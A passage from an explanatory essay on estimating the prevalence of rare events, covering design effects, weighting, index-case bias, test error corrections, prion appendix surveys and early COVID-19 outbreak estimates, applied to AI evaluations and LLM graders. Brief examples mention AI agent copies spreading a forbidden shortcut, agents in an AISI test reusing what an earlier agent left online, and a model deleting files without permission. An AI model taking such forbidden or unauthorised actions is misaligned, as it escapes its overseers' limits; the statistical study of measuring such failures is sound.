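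The framework leaves out some biases. It treats all infections without the variant as alike and assumes sampling is even across places and over the study period. If the variant is common in a province that sends few samples, the coefficients will not correct for that. Wohl and colleagues advise recalculating the ratio when testing practices change substantially, as happened when people began testing themselves for COVID-19 at home.

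### Clustered samples

Patients at one clinic often live near each other and may have caught closely related parasites. Once a programme has tested a few of them, another patient from that clinic adds less information than a patient from elsewhere would. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. The ICC is zero if knowing a patient's clinic does not help predict their result, and one if all patients at each clinic have the same result.

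The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. With m samples from each cluster,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise.

*Plasmodium falciparum molecular surveillance to inform the Mozambican National Malaria Control Programme*, a study protocol, describes a plan to collect 60 samples from each of 12 clinics in a region, 720 in all, to check whether the prevalence of gene deletions that make rapid tests miss infections is above the 5% threshold. Past data suggest an ICC of 0.05. The design effect is then 1 + 59 × 0.05, or 3.95, so the 720 samples are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. If the ICC were 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 104. The protocol gives a 92.4% chance of detecting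 a prevalence above the threshold with the lower ICC and a 78.6% chance with the higher one.

Collecting more samples from the same clinics would not help much. However many patients a clinic tests, its samples are equivalent to at most 1/ICC independent samples, which is 20 when the ICC is 0.05, so the 12 clinics could never provide the equivalent of more than 240. If the programme took ten samples from each of 72 clinics instead, the same 720 samples would be equivalent to about 497 independent ones, though reaching that many clinics would cost far more.

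A survey with too few clinics may be unable to reach its target precision. Suppose a programme wants to measure a mutation with a prevalence of 30% to within five percentage points, and the ICC is 0.02. By the formula that Mayor and colleagues give, ten clinics would need 90 samples each, or 900 in total. Seven clinics would need 580 each, or 4,060 in total, and with six clinics no number of samples would be enough.

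Planners often assume a design effect without calculating it. *Widespread pfhrp2/3 deletions and HRP2-based false-negative results in southern Ethiopia* reports a survey of 370 patients at ten clinics, planned with an assumed design effect of 2. With 37 patients per clinic, this implies an ICC of 0.028. With Mozambique's ICC of 0.05, the design effect would have been 2.8. Mayor and colleagues say that researchers generally consider a design effect of 1.5 or 2 reasonable, but that much larger values are plausible.

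The ICC depends on what the survey measures. Alegana, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Malaria prevalence metrics in low- and middle-income countries*, estimated it for 20 national household surveys in nine African countries. In Liberia in 2011, where about half of young children had malaria, the design effect was 1.83 for malaria and 2.52 for fever. In Rwanda in 2010–2011, where malaria prevalence was 2%, the design effect was only 1.01. But the ICC can still be high when prevalence is low. A newly arrived resistance mutation may be common in one district and absent everywhere else, and Mayor and colleagues note that resistance markers vary strongly between places within a country.

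Clustering also raises the upper bound when a survey finds no cases. With no detections in 720 independent samples, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.4%. Using the effective sample size of 182 raises it to 1.6%. This adjustment is approximate, and the ICC has to come from other studies because data without any cases contain no information about how cases cluster.

Investigators who have a few detections should check where each one came from. Three resistant infections at three distant clinics suggest a widespread variant, while three at one clinic may belong to a single local outbreak. *Systematic review of the status of pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletion* criticises an Eritrean study that reported deletions in more than 80% of infections at one hospital but had only 51 patients in total. Such a result is a good reason to survey other hospitals, but it doesn't reliably show how common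 the deletions are across the country.

### Repeated runs and linked agents

In AI testing, the clusters are often prompts. A developer may run each prompt many times, but rollouts of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. According to *evalci* (2026), a description of software for comparing evaluation results, standard errors that account for repeated sampling can be more than three times the usual ones. The design effect is the square of that ratio, so it can exceed nine.

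Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC of AI agents on two sets of questions, mostly with 64 runs per question. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, far higher than in the malaria surveys. They regard a high ICC as a good sign because it means an agent behaves consistently on the same task, but it also means that repeated runs add little to an estimate of the average over many tasks.

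With an ICC of 0.5, 400 rollouts from ten prompts have a design effect of 20.5, so they give about as much information as 20 independent ones. Spreading them over 100 prompts raises that to 160. Mustahsan and colleagues also find that, for a fixed budget, it is better to use more prompts with fewer runs each. In their example, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. That example assumes an ICC of about 0.83, higher than any they measured, but the reduction would still be 65% at an ICC of 0.5.

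These ICCs are for correct answers, and those for rare failures could be quite different. A failure might occur almost every time on a few unusual prompts and never on others, in which case the ICC would be close to one. Suppose a developer runs 20 prompts 100 times each and sees no failures. Treating the 2,000 rollouts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate. If the prompt entirely determines whether the model fails, the developer has tested only 20 independent cases, and the bound is 14%. The 0.15% bound is correct only if the developer wants the average failure rate on just those 20 prompts.

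Several copies of an agent can also form a cluster. Suppose 500 copies work on one task and share files. One finds a forbidden shortcut and posts it, and 300 others use it. The observed rate is about 60%, but if nearly all the copies would have behaved well without that post, only one independent event occurred. We can infer little from it about how often such an event would start in another group of agents. In AISI's July 2026 test, later agents similarly used what an earlier one had left online. Investigators of such incidents should report the number of separate origins as well as the number of agents involved.

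### Random subsampling, weighting and oversampling

The simplest remedy for a biased choice of samples is to choose at random. A laboratory that can sequence 500 of its 5,000 positive samples should pick them at random rather than take the most severe cases or the first to arrive. This removes the bias from the laboratory's choice, but any bias in who got tested remains.

Random sampling across a whole country is usually impractical, so programmes choose clinics at random and then patients within them. They can give every patient the same chance of selection by making each clinic's chance proportional to its number of patients and taking the same number of patients from each chosen clinic. A clinic with 1,000 patients is then ten times as likely to be chosen as one with 100, but each of its patients is a tenth as likely to be picked if it is chosen. Some programmes use a fixed set of clinics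 instead, which is cheaper. Mayor and colleagues consider this a pragmatic alternative if the clinics are chosen carefully, though it can introduce bias.

AI developers can also reduce clustering by taking only one conversation from each user. But a user with 1,000 conversations then counts as much as a user with one, so the sample estimates a rate per user. The developer would have to weight the results to recover the rate per conversation.

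Stratification means dividing the population into groups, or strata, and sampling each separately. If the chances of selection differ between strata, investigators weight each sample by one divided by its chance of selection. A patient with a one in ten chance of selection therefore counts as ten patients.

Suppose a country has 100,000 malaria infections, 5,000 of them in a border region where resistance seems likely. A programme tests 500 infections from the border and 500 from the rest of the country. It finds 15 resistant infections at the border and one elsewhere:

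| | Border region | Rest of country |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Tested | 500 | 500 |
| Weight of each sample | 10 | 190 |
| Resistant infections found | 15 | 1 |
| Estimated resistant infections | 150 | 190 |

The weighted total is 340 resistant infections, a prevalence of 0.34%. Dividing the 16 detections by the 1,000 samples would give 1.6%, almost five times too high.

Oversampling the border produced 16 detections, whereas a simple random sample of 1,000 would yield three or four at this prevalence. The extra detections help in finding and studying the variant, but they don't make the national estimate more precise. Its standard error is about 190 infections, nearly the same as for the simple random sample, because one patient accounts for more than half of the estimate. If that patient had tested negative, the estimate would have fallen to 150, but the rule of three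 would still have given an upper limit of 570 resistant infections outside the border region. To estimate national prevalence, the programme should have taken more of its samples from the rest of the country.

Unequal weights also reduce precision when they are unrelated to the variant. Leslie Kish's formula then gives the effective sample size as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each sample. If half of 1,000 samples have a weight of 1 and half have a weight of 9, they give about the same precision as 610 equally weighted samples.

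Weighting requires knowing each sample's chance of selection, and every member of the population must have some chance of being selected. Weighting cannot account for people who never visit a clinic or conversations that a developer does not keep. Analysts can instead adjust a sample to match the population's age, sex or education, but this works only if, within each group, the people they reached resemble those they missed.

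### The case that prompted the investigation

Many investigations begin when someone notices a case, which epidemiologists call the index case. Counting it as if it were drawn at random biases the estimate upwards. Suppose a doctor reports a patient with resistant malaria, and the programme then tests 50 other randomly chosen patients at the same clinic and finds no more. Including the index case gives one in 51, or 2%. But the programme tested at this clinic only because of that case, so the count could never have been zero. The random sample alone has no cases in 50 patients, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% and no evidence of further resistant infections.

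Leaving out the index case does not make the clinic typical of the country. If 1,000 clinics each test 50 patients and the true prevalence is 0.1% everywhere, about 49 clinics will find at least one case by chance. Investigators who hear only from those clinics will see an average prevalence of about 2%, 20 times the true one. To get the right answer, they have to include the roughly 950 clinics that found no cases.

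If investigators cannot trace the clinics without cases, they can adjust the calculation by dividing the probability of each count by the probability of at least one case. The best-fitting prevalence for a clinic with exactly one reported case is then zero. Every clinic in the data set has at least one case, however rare the variant is, so a single case is not evidence against even a very low prevalence.

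The same problem affects the rate of 10 in 122 runs from AISI's test, because staff searched those runs only after a security alert. The rate describes that evaluation, but it is probably too high for AISI's evaluations overall, most of which raised no such alert. AISI's audit of its earlier evaluations could supply the missing denominator if AISI also reports how many runs it searched without finding anything.

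In the adaptive survey designs that Mayor and colleagues describe, investigators may add samples from neighbouring sites whenever they find a variant. This is an efficient way to find more cases, but the share of positive samples will overstate prevalence unless the analysis accounts for the rule that triggered the extra sampling.

### Large biased samples

A very large sample can give a worse estimate than a small random one. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample average is the product of three factors:

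error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that the sample covers, and σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity, which for a prevalence is √(P(1 − P)). The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between a person's value and whether the sample includes that person. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero, and closer still in larger populations. When people choose whether to respond, ρ does not necessarily shrink as the population grows.

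The effective sample size is roughly f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ², where f is the fraction of the population sampled and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having the trait being counted. Meng estimated from a survey about the 2016 American presidential election that ρ was about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, responses from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. The true value would be about 76 standard errors from the estimate, far outside the usual 95% interval.

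Sampling a large share of the population does not necessarily overcome the bias. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) says that a 99% sample would have almost no error even if it were somewhat biased, but that smaller shares do not offer the same protection. By Meng's formula, with a ρ of 0.05, a sample of half the population is worth at most 400 random responses, while a 99% sample is worth about 40,000.

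*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three surveys with official records of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week. Its effective sample size was below ten in April 2021, and by May it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses per wave, but its error was about 4 points, and its 95% intervals included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Its organisers had recruited people by post from a list of addresses and supplied internet access to those without it.

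The official records could have been wrong too. Bradley and colleagues calculated that if the records were off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error would still have been between 14 and 20 points.

Weighting did not solve the problem. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. The Census Bureau weighted by education and race, which led to a design effect of 4.4 to 4.8, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high. Within the groups it used for weighting, people who responded were probably more likely to be vaccinated than those who did not.

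For rare variants, the bias can be large even when ρ is tiny. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations, a failure occurs in 0.1% of them, and a developer's log contains 1 million. If conversations with the failure are twice as likely to enter the log, ρ is only about 0.003. The log will contain about 2,000 failures, giving an estimated rate of 0.2% with a 95% interval of 0.19% to 0.21%. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten failures. Its interval would be much wider, about 0.05% to 0.18%, but would include the true rate.

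The developer cannot measure the log's bias from the log alone, because it contains no information about the conversations it left out. Meng notes that investigators need outside evidence to estimate ρ, such as an election result. Here, the random sample can provide that evidence. Comparing the two rates suggests that the failure is overrepresented in the log by a factor of two, and the developer could use that factor to correct later estimates from the same log. But with only ten failures in the random sample, the factor could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 4.

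## Correcting for false alarms and missed cases

A test that makes mistakes gives a biased estimate of prevalence even when the sample is random. Sensitivity is the probability that the test flags a true case, and specificity is the probability that it clears an item that is not the variant. The false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. Missed cases make the variant look rarer than it is, while false alarms make it look more common. When the variant is rare, false alarms usually bias the estimate more, because nearly everything the test examines is something else.

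### Why most flags are false when the variant is rare

Suppose 10 in 100,000 conversations contain a certain failure, and a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 9 of the 10 failures. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,990 conversations, or about 100. Only 9 of the roughly 109 flagged conversations contain the failure, and the flagged share is about 11 times the true prevalence.

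The share of flags that are real is the positive predictive value:

P × sensitivity / (P × sensitivity + (1 − P) × (1 − specificity))

The same grader would be very reliable if the failure were common. The table gives the numbers per 100,000 conversations.

| True prevalence | Real flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 90 | 99% |
| 1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
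| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

As the prevalence falls from 0.01% to zero, the expected number of flags falls only from 109 to 100. A count of that size varies by about 10 by chance, so it is hard to tell from the number of flags whether a failure is rare or never happens.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, give the textbook case of a disease with a prevalence of 1% and a test that is right 95% of the time. Someone who tests positive has a 16% chance of being ill, but people tend to think the chance is about 95%.

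### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If investigators know the sensitivity and specificity, they can work back from the flagged share to the prevalence. Call the flagged share A. It consists of real flags and false ones:

A = P × sensitivity + (1 − P) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in P gives

A = (1 − specificity) + P × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for P gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

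P = (A + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the test would produce if there were no cases. Dividing by the denominator then corrects for missed cases. In the example, (0.00109 − 0.001)/0.899 recovers the true prevalence of 0.0001.

The correction can be tiny when the variant is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies it to a classifier that looks for security vulnerabilities in "skills", which are add-on packages for AI agents. The classifier caught 52 of 63 vulnerable skills in a validation set and cleared 129 of 137 harmless ones. It flagged 26.1% of skills in the full study, and the corrected figure was 26.5%. The two figures are close because this classifier's false alarms and misses cancel out when around 25% of skills are vulnerable. If only 0.1% had been vulnerable, it would have flagged about 5.9% of all skills.

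The corrected estimate becomes negative when the flagged share is below the false-alarm rate. In the example, this happens whenever the grader flags fewer than 100 conversations, which it would do by chance about 18% of the time. With 95 flags, the formula gives −6 failures per 100,000. Investigators usually report zero instead, which is reasonable for a single survey as long as they also give an upper bound. Replacing negative values with zero before averaging many surveys would bias the average upwards. A strongly negative result suggests that the assumed specificity is too low for the population tested.

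The estimate also becomes unstable, and its interval can widen sharply, when the formula's denominator, known as Youden's J, is close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). When J is exactly zero, the test flags true cases and everything else at the same rate, so its results contain no information about prevalence.

### How precisely the specificity must be known

Small errors in the assumed specificity have large effects on the corrected prevalence. With 109 flags per 100,000 and an assumed specificity of 99.9%, the corrected prevalence is 10 per 100,000. Using a specificity of 99.95% would raise it to 66 per 100,000, and using 99.89% would put it slightly below zero.

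Testers measure specificity by running the test on samples they know to be negative. By the rule of three, they need about 30,000 known negatives with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that specificity is above 99.99%. If there is one false alarm, they need about 47,000. Even a specificity of 99.99% would allow 10 false alarms per 100,000, as many as there are failures in the example. Keeping false alarms to a tenth of the real flags would require a false-alarm rate below 0.9 per 100,000, which would take about 330,000 known negatives to demonstrate.

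A COVID-19 antibody survey had this problem. In April 2020, a Stanford University team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus. Fifty (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for sex, ethnicity and place of residence, the team reported a prevalence of 2.5% to 4.2%. This implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as the official count, and a death rate among infected people of only 0.12% to 0.2%.

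Gelman and Carpenter report that the test correctly gave negative results for 399 of 401 samples known to be negative. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate therefore runs from about 0.06% to 1.8%. Rates in that range would produce between 2 and 60 false alarms among 3,330 people, so all 50 positive results could have been false.

Gelman and Carpenter reanalysed the survey with a Bayesian model that treats the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as unknowns. They fitted it jointly to the 50 positives in the survey, the 399 correct negatives, and the 103 of 122 known infections that the test had detected. The model restricts all three unknowns to between 0 and 100%, so it cannot produce a negative prevalence. With uniform priors, the 95% interval for the prevalence was 0 to 1.8%.

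Simpler methods can underestimate the probability that prevalence is near zero. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) finds that the posterior for Santa Clara has a second peak at zero. The delta method, a common approximation built around the best estimate, can miss this peak.

The Stanford team then collected more validation data. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) gives the new total as 3,308 correct results from 3,324 known negatives. If the specificity was the same in Santa Clara, the survey should have produced roughly 9 to 26 false alarms, far fewer than the 50 positives it found. But the data came from 13 studies whose results were not consistent with a single specificity.

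Gelman and Carpenter therefore used a hierarchical model, in which each study has its own sensitivity and specificity, drawn from a common distribution. With weak priors on how much studies differ, the interval for the prevalence was 0 to 16%. The upper limit was high because only three studies measured sensitivity, too few to rule out that the test missed most infections. With a stronger prior, assuming studies differ only moderately, the interval was 0.1% to 2.1%. They concluded that the data were compatible with the team's claims but also with almost no infections. A Bayesian model can show how much an estimate depends on uncertain error rates, but reducing that uncertainty takes more validation data or a well-founded assumption.

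### The British appendix surveys

In the 1980s and 1990s, people in Britain ate meat from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Some later developed variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease, and by 2020 doctors had identified 178 cases in the United Kingdom. Because an abnormal form of the prion protein can build up in the appendix before symptoms appear, pathologists could look for hidden infections by staining appendixes that surgeons had removed for other reasons.

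*Prevalence of lymphoreticular prion protein accumulation in UK tissue samples* (Hilton, Ghani and colleagues, 2004) reports the first full survey, which also included some tonsils. *Prevalence in Britain of abnormal prion protein in human appendices* (Gill, Spencer and colleagues, 2020) gives the results of the two surveys that followed.

| Survey | Positive samples | Per million (95% interval) |
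|---|---|---|
| First: operations in 1995–1999 | 3 of 12,674 | 237 (49–692) |
| Second: people born 1941–1985, operations from 2000 | 16 of 32,441 | 493 (282–801) |
| Third: operations in 1962–1979 | 2 of 14,692 | 136 (16–492) |
| Third: people born in 1996 or later | 5 of 14,824 | 337 (110–787) |

The first survey implied that about 3,800 people aged 10 to 30 were carrying the infection, with an interval of 785 to 11,128. A model based on diagnosed cases had predicted at most 540 future cases. Hilton and colleagues suspected that two of their three positives were false, because the staining looked different from that in known patients. Counting only the third gives 79 per million, with an interval of 2 to 440.

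The test's sensitivity was also uncertain. *Accumulation of prion protein in tonsil and appendix*, an interim report on the first survey, reports positive results for 19 of 20 appendixes taken from vCJD patients after death. But only three appendixes removed before patients fell ill were available, and one of those, removed about ten years before symptoms began, tested negative. With two positives out of three, the 95% interval for sensitivity to early infection is 9% to 99%. If the test missed half of early infections, the true prevalence would be about twice the measured one.

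An advisory committee had recommended a control group, so the third survey looked at people who should have had little or no exposure to BSE. Its designers expected very few positives or none. They found seven in 29,516 samples, or 237 per million. This rate was lower than in the second survey, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Gill and colleagues suggest that either a small share of people have abnormal prion protein in their appendix for reasons unrelated to BSE, or exposure to BSE began earlier and lasted longer than people believed.

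On the first interpretation, the positives in the third survey are false alarms for BSE, even if the staining correctly detected the protein. Their rate of 237 per million is then an estimate of the background rate. Subtracting it from the second survey's 493 per million leaves about 256 BSE infections per million in that survey's population. The approximate 95% interval runs from below zero to about 550, so there might be no hidden BSE infections.

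On the second interpretation, all the positives are real. About one in 2,000 people in the most exposed generations would carry the infection, and so would some people in groups previously considered safe. A cut-off such as being born after 1996 would then not reliably identify low-risk people, which matters for precautions with blood and surgical instruments.

*Specificity of lymphoreticular accumulation of prion protein for variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* (2004) reports prion protein in lymphoid tissue from every vCJD case examined, and in none of the other conditions. But ruling out a background rate of 237 per million would take about 12,700 known negatives that all test negative, and the first survey's results show that it is hard to be sure a sample is negative.

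The timing is consistent with wider exposure. Both positives from the older operations date from 1977–1979, and all five younger people who tested positive were born between 1996 and 2000. Cattle may have had BSE for several years before vets identified it in 1986, and some animals born after the 1996 feed ban also caught it. But Gill and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and it was not statistically significant in either group.

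Almost all vCJD patients have two copies of one version of the prion gene, but four of the seven positives in the third survey had one copy of each version. This could mean that the protein had another cause, or that people with other genotypes can carry the infection for much longer without becoming ill.

Gill and colleagues say that neither interpretation is entirely satisfactory and that both could be partly right. The surveys don't seem to support a stronger conclusion. Even if all the positives are BSE infections, the small number of patients so far suggests that possibly none of these carriers will develop symptoms.

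### Retesting, repeat samples and control groups

Laboratories can reduce false alarms by retesting every positive with a different method. Suppose investigators recheck the 109 flagged conversations using a method with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If its errors are independent of the grader's, about 8 real failures and 1 false alarm remain, so the positive predictive value rises from 8% to 89%. But if 20 of the false alarms come from conversations that resemble the failure so closely that both methods flag them, about 21 false alarms remain and the positive predictive value is only 28%.

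The appendix surveys already used extra antibodies and independent experts, which reduce staining and reading errors but cannot show whether the protein came from BSE. *Conservation of vCJD Strain Properties After Extraction and In Vitro Propagation* describes a method that extracts the abnormal protein from archived tissue and multiplies it, so that researchers can compare its properties with those of the vCJD strain. This would be a more informative second test because it examines the protein's strain properties, which the other checks do not.

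Rechecking flagged conversations does not show how many failures the first test missed. In the example, one failure remains among the 99,891 unflagged conversations. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of these and find no failures, the upper bound is still about 300 missed failures per 100,000, which is 30 times the true prevalence.

Repeat samples from the same individual reduce missed cases, as in the primate surveys that Miller and colleagues analysed. If each sample from an infected animal has a 50% chance of testing positive, four samples will detect 94% of infections.

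Counting an animal as infected if any of its samples tests positive also increases false alarms. With a specificity of 99.9% per sample, four samples produce about 400 false alarms per 100,000 uninfected animals instead of 100. Requiring two positives out of four reduces false alarms to less than one per 100,000 and still catches 69% of infections, provided that errors in different samples are independent. Running an AI grader four times on the same transcript would help much less, because a passage that causes an error once will probably cause it again.

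A control group lets investigators measure the false-alarm rate under real conditions. An AI developer looking for cases where a model deletes files without permission could also grade conversations in which the model had no access to files. *Checking individuals and sampling populations with imperfect tests* (2020) explains that this works because errors in the assumed sensitivity and specificity affect both groups alike, so the difference in prevalence can be estimated more reliably than the prevalence in either group.

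Both groups have to be large, though. With 100,000 conversations in each, the developer would expect 109 flags in one and 100 in the other, and the difference of 9 would be smaller than its standard error of about 14. Each group would need about a million conversations for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The control group must also be truly negative, which was in doubt in the third appendix survey. *The First Evaluation of Proteinase K-Resistant Prion Protein (PrPSc)* reports no positives in 86 Korean appendixes, using a different laboratory method. Its upper bound on prevalence is 3.4%, about 70 times the prevalence in the second British survey, so it cannot settle whether the third survey's controls were truly negative.

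### Labelled data for AI graders

Developers increasingly use language models to grade outputs because people cannot read millions of them. To correct a grader's results, they need a calibration set of outputs that both people and the grader have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines the Rogan–Gladen correction with an interval that includes the uncertainty from this set. In their simulations, the corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the usual interval around the uncorrected score almost never did.

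Suppose the grader labels n outputs, and the calibration set has m₁ true failures and m₀ outputs without the failure. The variance of the corrected estimate is then approximately

[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − P)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + P² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. When failures are rare, P² is minute, so the third term hardly matters and almost all the uncertainty comes from the second. For the grader in the example, minimising the variance would take about 1,000 labelled negatives for every labelled failure. Lee and colleagues also give a simpler rule that uses the flagged share in place of the true prevalence. It gives a ratio of only about 90 to 1 here, because false alarms inflate the flagged share.

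When a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, the developer would need about 124,000 labelled negatives to bring the standard error down to that same rate, even if the grader labelled an unlimited number of conversations. People could achieve the same standard error without a grader by reading only 10,000 randomly chosen conversations.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. For a rare failure, their condition roughly means that the grader's false-alarm rate must be lower than the failure rate. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Both benchmarks involve outcomes far more common than one in 10,000.

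Real calibration sets are often small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to decide whether 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers made similar points. In the calibration set, the grader correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The correction was suitable there, and the intervals allowed for both calibration error and clustering by paper. But three false alarms in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from 0.7% to 9%, so the same calibration set would be little use for measuring a failure with a prevalence of 0.1%.

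When a detector with known sensitivity flags nothing, investigators can allow for missed cases by dividing the rule-of-three upper bound by the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 20%, no flags in 2,000 outputs would give an upper bound of 0.75% instead of 0.15%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that caught only about 20% of defect patterns in AI agents that handle customers' transactions. The grader flagged nothing on one data set, and the paper concludes that a flagged share near zero is uninformative about the true prevalence. That conclusion is too strong if the sensitivity is known, but the correction would not have been valid in this study, because the 20% was a share of defect patterns, whereas the grader flagged individual turns of a conversation.

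### When error rates differ in deployment

A calibration set usually contains a much higher share of failures than real use, because developers need enough failures to measure sensitivity. This difference does not bias the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses only the probability of a flag given the true label. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of failures changes, as long as that probability stays the same for each label.

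An alternative, prediction-powered inference, takes the grader's average over all outputs and adds the average difference between human and grader labels in the calibration set. The result is biased if the share of failures in the calibration set differs from that in real use. But if the calibration set is a random sample of real use, the method works even when the grader's error rates differ from those in every earlier test. A refinement, PPI++, gives the grader less weight when its labels add little precision. The choice of method should therefore depend on how the developer collected the labelled data.

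The condition that error rates stay the same can fail even with the same grader and instructions, because specificity also depends on what the negatives are like. Suppose a grader looks for help with hacking. It wrongly flags 5% of conversations about fictional hackers and 0.05% of other harmless conversations. If 1% of the harmless conversations in the calibration set are about fictional hackers, the measured false-alarm rate is about 0.1%. If 3% are in real use, the false-alarm rate there is about 0.2%. With 10 real failures per 100,000 conversations, the corrected estimate would be about 120 per 100,000.

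Sensitivity can change too. If the failures that developers write for a calibration set are more blatant than those in real use, the grader will miss more than they expect. A new version of the model being graded may also fail in ways that are harder to recognise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that developers can reuse one calibration set for several models only if the grader's error rates are the same for all of them. The study of reviewers made a similar assumption when it applied error rates from comparisons involving AI reviews to pairs of human reviews, and it calls the assumption plausible but untested.

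*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers platforms that weight content by how many people see it and oversample items with a high risk score. If the grader makes more mistakes on risky or popular items, error rates from a validation set chosen for convenience will give the wrong correction. The paper recommends drawing validation items at random from the sample the grader labels and applying the same weights to them. Developers would have to repeat this whenever the grader, the model or its users change noticeably, and for a very rare failure each round could require tens of thousands of human labels.

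## Inferring spread from when and where the first cases appear

Investigators can infer a large hidden outbreak from a few known cases if they understand how cases are detected. The reporting delay, the number of people who fly out of a city, or the number of infections per case of paralysis can help them estimate the probability of detection.

### What the first detection implies

Suppose each infection has a 1% chance of being detected, independently of the others. Sometimes the first infection is detected and sometimes several hundred go unnoticed, but on average the first one detected is the 100th. If the chance of detection is d, the average is 1/d. This average doesn't depend on how fast the disease spreads, because it is a number of infections rather than a length of time.

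The outbreak keeps growing while the patient falls ill, gets tested and waits for the result. If it grows at a steady rate,

infections by the time of the report ≈ (1/d) × 2^(delay / doubling time)

With a detection probability of 1%, a delay of 14 days and a doubling time of 7 days, the outbreak doubles twice and reaches about 400 infections. Other delays and doubling times give very different results for the same single detection:

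| Delay | Doubling every 3.5 days | Every 7 days | Every 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 400 | 200 | 140 |
| 14 days | 1,600 | 400 | 200 |
| 28 days | 25,600 | 1,600 | 400 |

Even if investigators know all three inputs exactly, the first detection has a 95% chance of falling anywhere between the 3rd and the 368th infection. After two doublings, that range becomes about 12 to 1,500 infections, with a median of about 280. The true range is wider because small outbreaks grow erratically and some die out.

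More detections narrow the range in relative terms. The third detection comes after 300 infections on average, with a 95% range of about 60 to 720. The upper limit is about 12 times the lower one, compared with more than 100 times for a single detection.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, derive a similar formula that measures the delay in generations of infection:

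expected infections ≈ k × R₀ᵍ / d

Here k is the number of detections needed to raise the alarm and g is the number of generations during the delay. R₀ is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. The simulation model behind the formula predicted the date each of the 50 US states would detect its first COVID-19 case, with an average error of about one week.

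Liu and colleagues used the model to ask whether better surveillance would have caught COVID-19 earlier in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors first identified it. They estimate that about 3,400 people had been infected by the time doctors identified the disease. Routine testing of hospital patients would have found the virus at about 2,300 infections, but only three days earlier, because the outbreak was growing so fast. Testing wastewater would have found it later than doctors did, at about 4,600. The gain can be much larger for a slow epidemic. They estimate that hospital monitoring could have detected HIV/AIDS 110 weeks earlier.

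### Estimating Wuhan's outbreak from three travellers

By 16 January 2020, China had confirmed 41 cases of the new coronavirus in Wuhan. Thailand had found two infected travellers from the city and Japan one. Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues at Imperial College London saw that three exported cases were too many for such a small outbreak. In *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (2020), they estimated the outbreak's size from the number of people who fly abroad.

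They made the calculation in four steps:

1. About 3,301 passengers a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served 19 million people. On any given day, a resident had a chance of 3,301/19,000,000, or about 1 in 5,756, of leaving the country.
2. An infected person could travel and still be detected abroad for about ten days. This detection window consisted of five or six days before symptoms and another four or five before the patient reached hospital.
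3. Multiplying the daily chance by ten gives the probability that a case would turn up abroad, about 1 in 576.
4. Three cases abroad therefore suggest 3 × 576, or about 1,727 cases in all.

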